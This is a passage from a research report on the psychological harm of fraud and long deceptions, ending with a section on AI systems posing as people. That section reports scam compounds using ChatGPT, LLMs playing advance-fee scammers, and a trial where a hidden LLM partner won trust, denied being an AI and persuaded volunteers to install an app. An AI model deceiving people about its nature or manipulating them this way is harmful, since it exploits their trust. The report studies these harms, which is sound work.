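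Among people who had lost money, serious reactions were far more common. In the FINRA survey, half of the 600 victims reported severe stress, 44% anxiety, 38% trouble sleeping and 35% depression. Rates were higher still among victims of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Hanoch and colleagues cite an online survey of 172 of them, in which 58% reported high levels of depression and 56% had enough symptoms for post-traumatic stress disorder, leaving aside the requirement of a threat to life or safety. People who were coping well had less reason to fill in such a survey, so the true rates among Madoff's victims were probably lower.

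Ganzini's group studied people in Oregon, many of them elderly, who had lost savings in a pyramid fraud, and found that their health was substantially worse than that of people of the same age and sex. The group also compared fraud victims with victims of violent crime. According to Bai and colleagues' summary, the fraud victims had about as much psychiatric distress, and in some respects more. These results are easy to overinterpret because the two papers had samples of only 72 and 77 people. With 77 people, a true rate of 30% could easily be measured as 20% or 40%, so two groups might look alike and still differ considerably.

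*Identity theft*, where criminals use somebody's personal details to pose as them, differs in that the victim is the person impersonated, who may never have spoken to the thief. Bai and colleagues cite a study of 2,513 older Americans by DeLiema, Burnes and Langton (2021) that linked identity theft to lasting distress and financial strain. Distress lasted longer in people who had been victimised repeatedly or for a long time. This is some evidence that copying a person's identity can hurt them without a false relationship. However, Bai and colleagues don't report how much more distressed the victims were, and having a bank account misused may feel quite unlike hearing a copy of one's own voice.

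### Which came first

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, so the victims' depression may have come before the fraud and made it more likely, which researchers call *reverse causation*. The psychologist Peter Lichtenberg has found that depressed older people with unmet social needs fell victim to fraud more often than others. Lonely people may have more reason to answer a stranger's message, and they may have nobody to show it to.

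A made-up example shows how strongly this can affect a survey. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 older people are depressed at the start of the year. During the year, fraudsters succeed with 15% of the depressed people and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that the fraud has no effect on anyone's mood. A survey at the end of the year would find:

| | Victims | Non-victims |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed before the fraud | 30 | 170 |
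| Not depressed before the fraud | 40 | 760 |
| Share depressed in the survey | 43% | 18% |

Victims would be more than twice as likely as non-victims to be depressed, even though the fraud had caused no depression. Now suppose the fraud does cause depression in one in ten of the 40 victims who had been well. That adds four cases, so 34 of the 70 victims (49%) are now depressed. The survey would show a gap of 30 percentage points between victims and non-victims, but the fraud would account for fewer than six of those points. A follow-up study that measured mood at the start of the year could exclude anyone already depressed. It would then find depression in 10% of the remaining victims and none of the remaining non-victims, which is the true effect on people who had been well.

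In *Associations Between Financial Fraud Victimization and Depressive Symptoms, Loneliness, and Suicidality*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,764 people aged 18 to 25 in Taiwan, recruited through advertisements on a social media platform. Of these, 839 had lost money to fraud in the previous five years. On a 30-point depression scale, the victims averaged 9.8 and the others 7.4, a difference of 2.4 points. The victims also reported more trouble with memory and with controlling impulses. After the researchers adjusted for these problems and for sex, age and education, the difference in depression scores fell to 1.0 point. On a loneliness scale running from 3 to 12, the difference fell from 0.9 points to 0.4.

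More than half of the original gap may reflect differences between people who do and don't become victims. But adjusting for depression could also have hidden part of the real harm. Depression makes it harder to concentrate, so if the fraud caused the depression, it would also have caused some of the memory trouble. Lin and colleagues think the link probably runs both ways.

A third factor can also cause both the fraud and the distress. World Bank research has linked limited access to credit with a higher risk of becoming a fraud victim, and the proposed reasons include impatience and the need to widen one's social network. Being short of money is also depressing, so researchers who ignored debt would attribute some of the distress of poverty to fraud.

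The Madrid results are some evidence that reverse causation isn't the whole explanation. Victims who suffered little financial damage were no more distressed than non-victims, but they should have been if distressed people were simply easier to cheat. All the frauds had also come to light at least four months before the interview, while the questionnaire covered only the previous four weeks. But that doesn't rule out a depression that had lasted for years, and the survey did not record respondents' earlier mental health.

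The best way to study how fraud affects victims' health and trust is to measure the same people before and after a fraud. Bai and colleagues describe only one of their 21 studies as longitudinal, and it measured trust, not health.

### Older victims

Older people seem to fall victim to online fraud less often than younger people, partly because they use the internet less. In the European survey, 17.7% of people aged 65 and over had experienced online fraud in the previous two years, compared with 31.9% of all respondents. For fraud of any kind, however, their risk was higher than that of younger people with similar internet and shopping habits. In US complaints data, *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults* (DeLiema and Witt, 2022) found that older people were less likely than those aged 30 and under to report losing money, but those who did lost hundreds of dollars more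 on average. The median reported loss among Americans aged 80 and over was $1,300 in 2021.

It is harder to say whether the same fraud hurts an older person more. Kemp and Erades Pérez found that European fraud victims aged 65 and over were less likely than younger victims to lose money, but more likely to report anger, irritation, embarrassment and harm to their physical health. Stress did not clearly differ by age. The researchers controlled for factors including finances, education and living with another adult, but not for health before the fraud. Older people are more likely to already have heart trouble or bad sleep, and may reasonably suspect that a scam made it worse.

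Older victims also have less time to earn the money back. Marti DeLiema, a gerontologist who studies fraud, told Knowable Magazine that a loss can determine how they live for the rest of their lives. A 35-year-old who loses $84,000 may recover by retirement, while Ruth, at 68, would probably have to live on less.

Studies specifically of elder financial exploitation tend to be small. Bai and colleagues include two that relied on people's own sense of having been exploited. In a study of 137 older Israelis, those who felt exploited had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. In a study of 103 older Americans, those who felt exploited had poorer overall health. Depression can make people more suspicious of others' motives, so it could lead some people to report exploitation that didn't happen.

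Longer follow-ups mostly track thinking and memory, and in several of them the decline began first. Hanoch and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 420 older people without dementia in the Chicago area for about five and a half years. Those whose thinking declined faster were more susceptible to scams. In another group of 935, people who were less aware of scams were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over about the next six years. Credit records for more than 80,000 Americans show a similar sequence, with people who developed dementia starting to miss payments about six years before their diagnosis.

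These findings complicate any study of older victims. Someone with early, undiagnosed dementia may lose money to a scammer and then become confused and withdrawn over the next few years. The family would naturally think the decline began with the fraud. Financial loss may also contribute to cognitive decline, since Pan and colleagues (2023) linked catastrophic losses to a higher risk of later decline and dementia in a large American sample. But those losses had many causes besides fraud, and undetected illness might have been one of them. None of these follow-ups shows how long an older victim's distress lasts after a fraud.

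### Suicidal thinking and suicide

A South Korean study by Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) linked fraud to a higher risk of suicide among older people, according to a summary by Bai and colleagues. They describe it as a population-based analysis with samples of between 22,483 and 36,008. They do not say whether the data were about individuals or regions, so it is unclear whether the fraud victims themselves had the higher risk.

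Researchers need individual data to compare people who experienced fraud with people who didn't, because regional data only let them compare places with more fraud and places with less. If suicide is more common in districts with more fraud, the people who died may never have encountered a scammer, and poverty or isolation could have raised both rates. Unless the Korean data turn out to be individual, the study is weak evidence that fraud raises a victim's own risk.

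Lin and colleagues did use individual data, asking the young people in Taiwan whether they had had any suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past month. Among fraud victims 6.1% said yes, compared with 2.2% of the others. After the same adjustments as for depression, the victims' odds were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). The estimate is imprecise because only 71 people in the whole survey answered yes. The question also combined passing thoughts with attempts, and some victims may have had suicidal thoughts before the fraud. The finding is still serious enough to justify asking fraud victims about suicidal thoughts.

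### Trust in other people

The best follow-up evidence concerns generalised trust. In *Trust No More?*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) used data from 2012 to 2020 from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey repeated with the same households about every two years. Bai and colleagues give the sample as 21,803 people. The researchers used logistic regression to model whether or not a person trusts others.

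Xia and colleagues found that fraud victims were less likely to be trusting for up to two years, after which their trust tended to recover. They call the fall significant, which in statistics means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a large enough sample, a drop from 55% to 50% of victims trusting others would be significant, as would a drop to 30%. Panel studies of crime victims in general have mostly found small average effects on trust, so a modest fall seems more likely.

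The timing is also approximate because the interviews were two years apart. Someone who was suspicious for three months could look the same as someone who was suspicious for twenty, so Xia and colleagues recommend more frequent interviews. Still, the result is fairly encouraging. Interviewers tend to meet victims while the fraud still dominates their lives, whereas a panel also includes people who have moved on.

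Victims of a long impersonation may not recover as quickly. The Chinese panel covered fraud in general, and if its victims resembled those in Wang and colleagues' survey, most had experienced telecommunications fraud, which had little connection with depression. Someone who discovers that a companion of eight months never existed has much more evidence that their own judgement fails. If a few such victims suffered a sharp, lasting loss of trust, the panel's average would hardly change.

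A question about trust in "most people" can also fail to detect distrust of particular institutions. More than 90% of the Madoff victims in the online survey said they had lost confidence in financial institutions. The effect also reached people who had not invested with Madoff. In places where many of his clients lived, people withdrew $363 billion from investment advisers after the fraud became public in 2008, according to a 2017 study described in Knowable Magazine. They withdrew more than similar people elsewhere and moved much of the money into banks. Many probably missed the stock market's recovery.

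That kind of caution can also harm individuals. Hanoch and colleagues quote one fraud victim who was afraid to decide what to do with the remaining money, saying "I can't make another mistake." Someone deceived by an impersonator might similarly refuse to meet anyone new. Ruth could tell a survey interviewer that most people are honest and still never again answer a message from a man she doesn't know.

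## Comparison with coercive control and with long deceptions that took no money

Fraud surveys reveal little about what a long deception does to someone beyond costing them money. Research on coercive control may help, because an abusive partner can do great damage without stealing anything. There are also a few cases in which someone kept up a false identity for years and never asked for money.

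### Tactics that fraudsters share with abusive partners

*Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) argued that romance fraudsters keep victims paying with non-violent tactics familiar from domestic abuse. The researchers compared interviews with 21 Australian victims, who had each lost at least A$10,000, against nine types of psychological abuse that other researchers had identified in violent relationships. According to their summary in The Conversation, *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break the hearts and wallets*, 16 of the victims (12 women and four men) described eight of the nine types between them. They did so without being asked directly about psychological abuse.

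Elisabeth Carter, a forensic linguist, studied the messages themselves, which don't depend on a victim's memory. *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) analysed in depth a single fraud in which "Avery", supposedly a boxing promoter, took £60,000 from "Mandy" over six months. *The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) extended the work to 71 extracts from 30 cases.

Isolation is the easiest of the tactics to recognise. The fraudsters in the Australian study quickly moved victims from the dating site to private messages, which they presented as a sign that the relationship was serious. They also encouraged secrecy. When one woman said her kids would kill her if they knew what she was doing, the fraudster told her that a grown woman didn't have to do what her kids said. Carter's *Inside Romance Frauds*, a short version of her 2021 analysis, describes a similar exchange. Mandy's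 family and friends were horrified when she told them about the first £6,000, and she wrote to Avery that she would not send another penny. Two minutes later he replied that friends are jealous, and that they would break up her relationship and leave her lonely forever.

Monitoring is harder from a distance, but fraudsters manage some of it. One fraudster watched for the small light that showed his Australian victim was online, and asked what the victim was doing there. Fraudsters can also fill the day with messages. Carter counts more than 88,000 interactions between "Roger" and "Camilla" in eleven months, or over 260 a day. A man with a job and other victims would struggle to keep that up, but an AI persona could do it easily and could notice within seconds whenever its target came online.

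Fraudsters also alternate warmth with anger, silence or threats. One Australian victim described being abused on the phone until there was no money left to send. Another fraudster vanished for two weeks, and her victim wondered whether she had been abducted. Avery mostly threatened Mandy with his own suffering. He told her that his bills were "killing my soul", and that a woman who loved him would do what she could to help. The next morning she wrote that she was taking a huge risk, and agreed to send £50,000, everything she had. In some of the cases Carter collected, criminals had saved intimate pictures during the romance and used them for blackmail once it stopped producing money.

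Making victims doubt their own judgement, often called gaslighting, can be blunt or gradual. Several victims told Cross that they felt the offender was deliberately leading them to question themselves. Avery worked more slowly. Early on he explained that a promoter has to spend a lot before making a profit, and mentioned that he had £500,000 riding on that day's fight. Nine days later he needed £6,000 within 48 hours to clear goods at a port, and reminded Mandy that he had told her about the goods before. She asked why he didn't have someone there to manage it. But by then the request fitted everything she thought she knew about his life, and she couldn't have doubted it without doubting all the earlier conversations as well.

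The overlap in tactics is convincing, but it is weaker evidence about harm. All the Australian victims had lost large sums, so the study cannot show how often the same tactics fail. Carter chose extracts to illustrate how fraudsters work and did not measure anyone's mental health. Many people also use one or two of these tactics without doing lasting damage, such as a pushy salesman who invents a deadline and discourages a customer from ringing her daughter. Estimating the harm requires studies that measured symptoms.

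### How closely coercive control is linked to symptoms

Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues (2023), in *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control*, found 68 studies that measured both coercive control by a partner and the victim's mental health. They could pool the results of 45. They also pooled results for psychological abuse in general, which includes insults and belittling, from the studies that measured it alongside coercive control.

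| Partner's behaviour | Symptoms | Studies | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | People with above-average symptoms: more abused half / less abused half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive control | Post-traumatic stress | 30 | 0.32 (0.28 to 0.37) | 60% / 40% |
| Coercive control | Depression | 35 | 0.27 (0.22 to 0.31) | 59% / 41% |
| Psychological abuse in general | Post-traumatic stress | 19 | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.42) | 61% / 39% |
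| Psychological abuse in general | Depression | 18 | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.40) | 61% / 39% |

A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means one perfectly predicts the other. The last column converts the correlations into numbers of people, assuming that abuse and symptoms both follow a bell curve. Suppose 200 people are ranked by how controlling their partners are. If control were unrelated to post-traumatic stress, 50 of the 100 people with the more controlling partners would have above-average symptoms. With a correlation of 0.32, about 60 would, compared with 40 of the other 100.

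That difference is real across a population, but it poorly predicts any one person's symptoms. Differences in control account for only about 10% of the variation in post-traumatic symptoms and 7% of the variation in depression, and many people with very controlling partners have few symptoms.

Lohmann and colleagues expected coercive control to show a stronger link than psychological abuse in general, but it didn't. They suspect this is because most questionnaires record whether a partner did certain things, such as making threats, and may not distinguish a threat that was part of years of domination from one made in a single bad argument. The recruitment setting made more difference. The correlation with post-traumatic stress was 0.40 in studies that recruited through shelters and support services, and 0.26 in studies of the wider community. Estimates of the harm of AI impersonation will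 probably also be higher when they are based on people who have sought help.

All the pooled results are cross-sectional, so they cannot show that the control came before the symptoms. Only about 4% of the pooled studies used an instrument that can support a diagnosis. The researchers also pooled simple correlations, which do not remove the effect of any physical violence in the same relationship. Physical violence has about the same correlation with post-traumatic stress (0.34, in an earlier meta-analysis that they cite). Some of the 0.32 may therefore reflect physical violence, which an online persona cannot inflict.

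### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference from coercive control is physical danger. Lohmann and colleagues describe coercive control as putting the victim in a state of terror and entrapment. Their examples include threats to kill the victim, the children or the pets. Ruth, the fictional widow, had no reason to think Daniel would hurt her. Blackmail with intimate pictures can cause fear, but Carter stresses that many romance frauds never reach that stage.

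An abused partner may also share a home, children and a bank account with the abuser, and leaving may mean moving to a shelter and going through a custody case. Ruth shares only a chat history with Daniel. But a fictitious home can also trap someone, as Jean Booth's plan to move in with Donnie trapped her.

A real abuser can follow his former partner to work or turn up at the school gate, whereas Daniel disappears once his operators lose interest. But the former partner can at least confront her abuser, see him in court, and keep some memories of things that happened, while Ruth has nobody to confront.

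Ruth could end all contact with Daniel in a few seconds by blocking him, which no woman living with a violent man can do. Carter objects that public advice to take steps like this assumes victims can step away from the manipulation and assess it calmly. She is right about the months before discovery, when the victim doesn't want to leave. Blocking matters more afterwards, when a victim who has decided to leave usually can, unless the fraudster has pictures of her or keeps coming back under new names. AI makes new names easier to create, so this advantage over abused partners may shrink.

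The comparison therefore explains why people stay in an online deception better than it predicts their symptoms afterwards. A deceiver can isolate people and make them doubt themselves using only words. But fear for their safety probably causes much of the post-traumatic stress in abused partners, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.32 figure to victims of AI personas as if they had lived with the same fear.

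### Women deceived by undercover police

For decades, British police sent undercover officers to live among political activists under false names, and some of the officers had long sexual relationships with women they met there. The men were physically present, but their identities were invented. They wanted intelligence or a convincing cover, not the women's money.

The best-documented case is that of Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about covert surveillance, set out the facts in *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2021). In 2003 Wilson moved to Nottingham and met "Mark Stone", who was really Mark Kennedy, a police officer with a wife and children. Their sexual relationship lasted until February 2005, when she moved to Barcelona. They stayed close friends until October 2010, when she learned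 who he was.

By then Kennedy had been lying to Wilson for seven years. She told the tribunal that the discovery had turned her life upside down, and that she felt cynically used and sexually violated. The judges recorded that she was deeply distressed and psychologically traumatised. Kennedy's interview with the Daily Mail made the hurt worse. Wilson also found out that other undercover officers had been in her life at various times since 1998. After a romance fraud, a friend might reassure the victim that most people are honest. Wilson would have had more reason to doubt this, because she had evidence that several people around her had not been.

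The Metropolitan Police and the National Police Chiefs' Council admitted that Kennedy had subjected her to inhuman and degrading treatment, which falls under the same article of the European Convention on Human Rights as torture. They also admitted that he had humiliated her and caused her mental suffering. An earlier police apology had said that such relationships caused "significant trauma". It is unusual for those responsible for a deception to admit its harm so fully.

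Other women have described similar reactions. Notes de Seguretat's *The abusive use of intimate relationships as a police infiltration tactic*, from a Catalan government blog on security, reports that "Alison", whose partner turned out to be the officer Mark Jenner, called the effects of the discovery devastating. Jenner said he had considered sex with women necessary to protect his cover. Donna McLean lived for two years with an officer she knew as Carlo Neri, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 24 Feb 2026* (2026), which covers her evidence to the judge-led Undercover Policing Inquiry.

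The Undercover Policing Inquiry could become the fullest record of what such deceptions do to people, but it may never finish. Its interim report (2023) left the impact on deceived women to be considered with evidence from later stages. The Home Office has since consulted on the Inquiry's future. People whom the police spied on called the consultation's questionnaire rigged, boycotted it and published their own report, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). They fear that ministers want to shut the Inquiry down. Separately, prosecutors have begun reviewing evidence against officers who deceived women into sex, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026).

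### How far the court evidence goes

The cases show that severe distress can follow a deception of this kind, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does. A tribunal decides whether someone's rights were violated, which does not require a representative sample. Eight women, including Wilson, brought the first claims. Women who found out and recovered quickly had less reason to sue, and others may still not know they were deceived.

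The police also chose not to cross-examine Wilson or her witnesses, so nobody tested that evidence in court. That is no reason to disbelieve her, but the judges' description of her as traumatised is not a clinical diagnosis. A finding of degrading treatment does not measure symptoms either, since Kennedy's conduct would have been degrading even if Wilson had recovered within a month.

The compensation does not measure the harm either. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal awarded Wilson £229,471.96 in the order that closed her case, *Kate Wilson v (1) Commissioner Of Police Of The Metropolis* (2022). Her claim to the tribunal included £87,809.45 in legal costs and £35,000 for non-financial harm. None of the award was for Kennedy's own actions, because she had already settled a separate civil claim over those.

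The claim does show that a deception can leave the victim poorer even when nobody steals anything. It listed about £95,000 in financial losses, apart from legal costs. Researchers comparing victims with and without theft would therefore still have to ask about lost work and the cost of treatment.

Several parts of Wilson's experience have no equivalent in AI impersonation. She had a sexual relationship with a man who was physically present. He was an agent of the state, his supervisor knew about the relationship, and the tribunal found that his deployment manager either knew or turned a blind eye. Her legal case then lasted a decade, and the judges accepted that the way the police conducted it had added to her distress. A victim of an AI persona might, however, have her own long struggle with a bank or a platform.

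### Kirat Assi and "Bobby"

Kirat Assi's case is closer to AI impersonation, because the deception took place entirely at a distance. Assi, a radio presenter in London, told her story in *Sweet Bobby*, a 2021 Tortoise Media podcast. Around 2010 she began exchanging Facebook messages with a cardiologist called Bobby, and after some years the friendship became a romance. They spoke by phone and over the internet, but he always gave a reason not to meet her or appear on camera. In 2018 she tracked down the real Bobby at his home, and he had no idea who she was. One of her cousins, a younger woman, had been posing as him throughout. Assi later brought a civil claim against her cousin, which ended in a settlement and an apology.

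Money does not seem to have been the motive, but by Assi's account the relationship came to closely resemble coercive control. Bobby grew jealous and wanted to know where she was, and she lost work, withdrew from friends and became unwell. The case adds to the research on fraudsters by suggesting that isolation and monitoring can do harm even when they are not used to get money.

The cousin also played dozens of other characters, including Bobby's relatives and friends, who vouched for him and for one another. When Assi had doubts, she could ask these characters, and they all confirmed the story. Keeping so many characters consistent by hand for years took extraordinary effort, which is probably one reason such cases are rare. An LLM with a stored file on each character could do much of that work, so someone with only a grudge or an obsession could attempt a similar deception without devoting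 so much of their life to it.

It is hard to say how much of Assi's suffering came from losing Bobby and how much came from being deceived by a relative she had trusted and confided in, the kind of betrayal that betrayal trauma theory predicts will hurt most. Ruth, by contrast, never knew the people behind Daniel. If a stranger in another country had deceived Assi, the discovery might have been easier to bear, but one case is not enough to tell. Her case also became famous because it was so extreme, and a similar deception that lasted three weeks would not have been made into a podcast.

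### What remains when no money is taken

Serious harm can occur without theft. Wilson and Assi both describe it, as do the four people in Whitty and Buchanan's interviews who paid their scammers nothing. These victims had lost a relationship, which is half of the "double hit" that romance fraud victims describe, and many had also lost confidence in their own judgement.

The Madrid survey seems to suggest the opposite, since bank customers whose finances had suffered little were no more distressed than people who reported no fraud. But nobody had courted those customers for months. The simplest explanation that fits all the findings, which is plausible but untested, is that deception without financial loss does little harm when the relationship is shallow but can do a great deal when it is deep.

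A proper test would have to include people who talked to a fake partner for months, paid nothing and moved on. Dating platforms could help find them. A platform that removes a fake account has a record of who wrote to it and for how long. It could tell those users the account was fake, offer them support and invite them to take a survey on their mood and trust, then repeat it a year later. The sample would include people who were little affected, and researchers could see whether distress rises with the length of contact.

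Such a survey could easily miss the loss of years in which a woman could have children, because this harm doesn't depend on how anyone feels. The tribunal found that the police relationships affected women more, partly because of the risk of pregnancy and partly because they interfered with these years. The deception of Assi took up most of her thirties. An AI persona poses no risk of pregnancy, but a woman of 37 who spends three years waiting for one to come home may lose her chance to have a family, even if she recovers from the grief.

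## What experiments and insiders show about AI systems that pose as people

Almost all the deceivers described so far were human. How far the evidence about them applies to AI depends on whether AI can win the same kind of trust as a human deceiver, and on how much of the deceiving it already does. Scam workers can describe how their operations use AI, and a few experiments have tested whether people notice that a partner is an AI or that a voice is cloned.

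### What insiders say about AI in scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found all of them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts. To protect the interviewees, they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

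The best-known figure from the interviews, that 87% of scam labour is scripted conversation, comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Roughly 260 of them followed playbooks to make first contact with targets and build trust. The other 40 or so managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered money and extracted it from victims. A Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting scripted lines and being trained to give targets "emotional value".

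Data from one division can't establish the figure for a whole industry, but the general picture is probably right, since 127 of the 145 insiders described workers systematically handing victims off to one another. The 87% is the share of staff whose work an LLM might be able to do, and it doesn't measure how much of that work LLMs were doing.

From late 2024 the team asked about AI directly. All 34 people interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Managers who feared government surveillance had told workers to avoid Chinese models. Fewer than 35% described trials of automation, and nobody reported an operation that had automated all the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. The 34 were not a random sample, and several may have worked in the same compounds, but even in a biased sample, all 34 would be unlikely to report using AI if it were rare in the business.

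Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an LLM. That may no longer be true. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026), Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten LLMs play a seller who asks for a delivery fee in advance and never sends the item. Eight played the part in almost every conversation. Running both sides of the chat cost about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained. A six-month courtship needs far more text, but even at a thousand times the cost, it would come to $25. In the test, 61% of conversations ended in a payment, but the buyers were also LLMs, so this rate doesn't show how people would respond.

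Insiders said that senior staff still extracted the money themselves, because this required improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of work. One victim's account illustrates this improvisation. After the victim had refused to invest for a long time, saying it was too risky, the scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. He then began to talk about moving to the same city.

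So a victim of one of these operations in 2025 was probably dealing with a person who used AI heavily. Someone had usually read at least part of what the victim wrote, if only to paste it into a chatbot. A victim who feels comforted, or more humiliated, by the thought that a person read their messages may well be right that one did.

### A week with a hidden AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could build trust without a human's help. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was human and the other was an LLM.

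Both partners followed a week-long plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, in which conversations gradually became more personal but stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform that a scammer would ask a victim to install.

Ten volunteers dropped out, leaving 14 women and eight men. Before learning about the AI, they rated both partners on several trust questionnaires.

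| What the statements covered | Example, paraphrased | p-value for the LLM's higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | I could confide in this partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Talking to this partner made me less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | This partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | I felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scores above | 0.007 |

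If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, the chance of seeing a difference in overall trust at least this large would be 7 in 1,000 (p = 0.007), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is strongest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability. This fits with romance fraud victims saying they mostly valued having someone who listened. One volunteer called the LLM a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive". Volunteers sent the LLM 70% to 80% of their messages, more than twice as many as they sent the human.

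In the app test, about ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) complied with the LLM and about four (18%) with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it, and whether it is significant depends on how many people complied with both. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, then six complied only with the LLM and none only with the human, which gives a p-value of 0.03 on the standard test for paired answers. If one of those four had refused the LLM, the p-value would be 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference may well be real, but it could disappear in a larger trial.

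### How much the trial can show

The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the LLM recommended a productivity app that it said it had helped to improve. Some volunteers might have tried an app as a small favour to a friend who had worked on it, whichever partner asked. A fairer test would have given both partners the same app and the same story.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, face violence if they miss their quotas. The trial therefore compares an LLM with amateurs. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, overlooks this difference when it cites the trial as direct evidence that generative AI "already outperforms human operators" at building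 trust and getting people to comply. A professional who talks to victims for twelve hours a day might have done much better than the staff.

Gressel and colleagues attribute the dropouts to lack of time or interest and report no sign of harm. But volunteers who found a partner dull would be expected to lose interest, so the dropouts matter to the compliance rates. If all ten had stayed and refused both apps, compliance would still have been higher for the LLM, at 31% compared with about 13% for the human.

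The setting probably made volunteers more trusting than they would be of a stranger who sent a wrong-number text. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think that a university had vetted the partners and that an app they recommended would be safe. Volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the trial can't show how many people would have ignored the LLM after the first message.

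Other features of the trial may have made the LLM look weaker than it would be in a real scam. Most volunteers had degrees, and Gressel and colleagues suspect they were more familiar with digital technology than typical targets. The trial lasted a week, while a scammer can take months. It also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Newer models are probably at least as good at friendly conversation, although some may more often refuse to deceive people.

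The finding least weakened by these problems is that an LLM can pass as a human friend over text for a week with adults who aren't expecting an AI. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them decided the partner was human. When the LLM forgot one volunteer's name, and another time introduced itself twice, a simple apology for being forgetful was enough to settle the matter. One volunteer asked directly about AI and accepted the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects.

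After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret old oddities once they know the truth. Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because people who had noticed no difference would have been guessing, and the chance of 20 or more correct guesses is less than 1 in 10,000. The volunteers must have noticed real differences without taking them as signs of AI. They also had a human partner for comparison, which made the choice much easier. A victim of an invented persona usually has only one partner to judge and may never think to ask whether it is a machine.

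Nobody seems to have published a replication as of December 2026. The trial was peer reviewed for the USENIX Security conference, where Gressel and colleagues presented it in 2026, but reviewers check a study without repeating it. The closest new experiment is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), with 401 participants. Some made decisions with help from "an advisor", without knowing whether it was another participant or an LLM. Human advisers had the same instructions as the LLM and argued for a randomly assigned position, which was the opposite of their own answer about half the time. This is a cleaner comparison of humans and LLMs as persuaders, but advice on a question is very different from a friendship. A replication of the week-long trial would need perhaps a couple of hundred people, the same app for both partners and some experienced human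 persuaders.

### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

The text-only trial also didn't test voices, which matter most in impersonation of a known person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything.

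Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they still mistook about four in ten clones for real people.

Percentages like these mix up two things, which are how well people can hear a difference and how ready they are to call a voice fake. Someone who called every clip fake would catch all the clones without hearing any difference at all. Researchers separate the two with a measure of *discriminability*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

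d′ = z(share of clones called AI) − z(share of real voices called AI)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell clones from real voices, and higher values mean they can tell them apart more easily. The first three listeners in this table are made up.

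| Listener | Clones called AI | Real voices called AI | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Trusting | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) | 1 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Average in Barrington and colleagues' test | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.27 − (−0.45) | about 0.7 |

The suspicious listener catches far more clones than the trusting one, but can't hear the difference any better. She also mistakes more real voices for clones, so in real life she would hang up on more scammers and more genuine relatives. A d′ of 0.7 is low. If someone with that score heard a clone and a real voice one after the other and had to pick the clone, they would be right about 70% of the time.

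*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found even worse performance. The researchers played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. Two American men voiced half of the calls, and the other half used AI voices that didn't copy any particular person. Listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure". Average accuracy was 37.5%, and d′, a measure of how well listeners could tell the two kinds of voice apart, was close to zero. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones.

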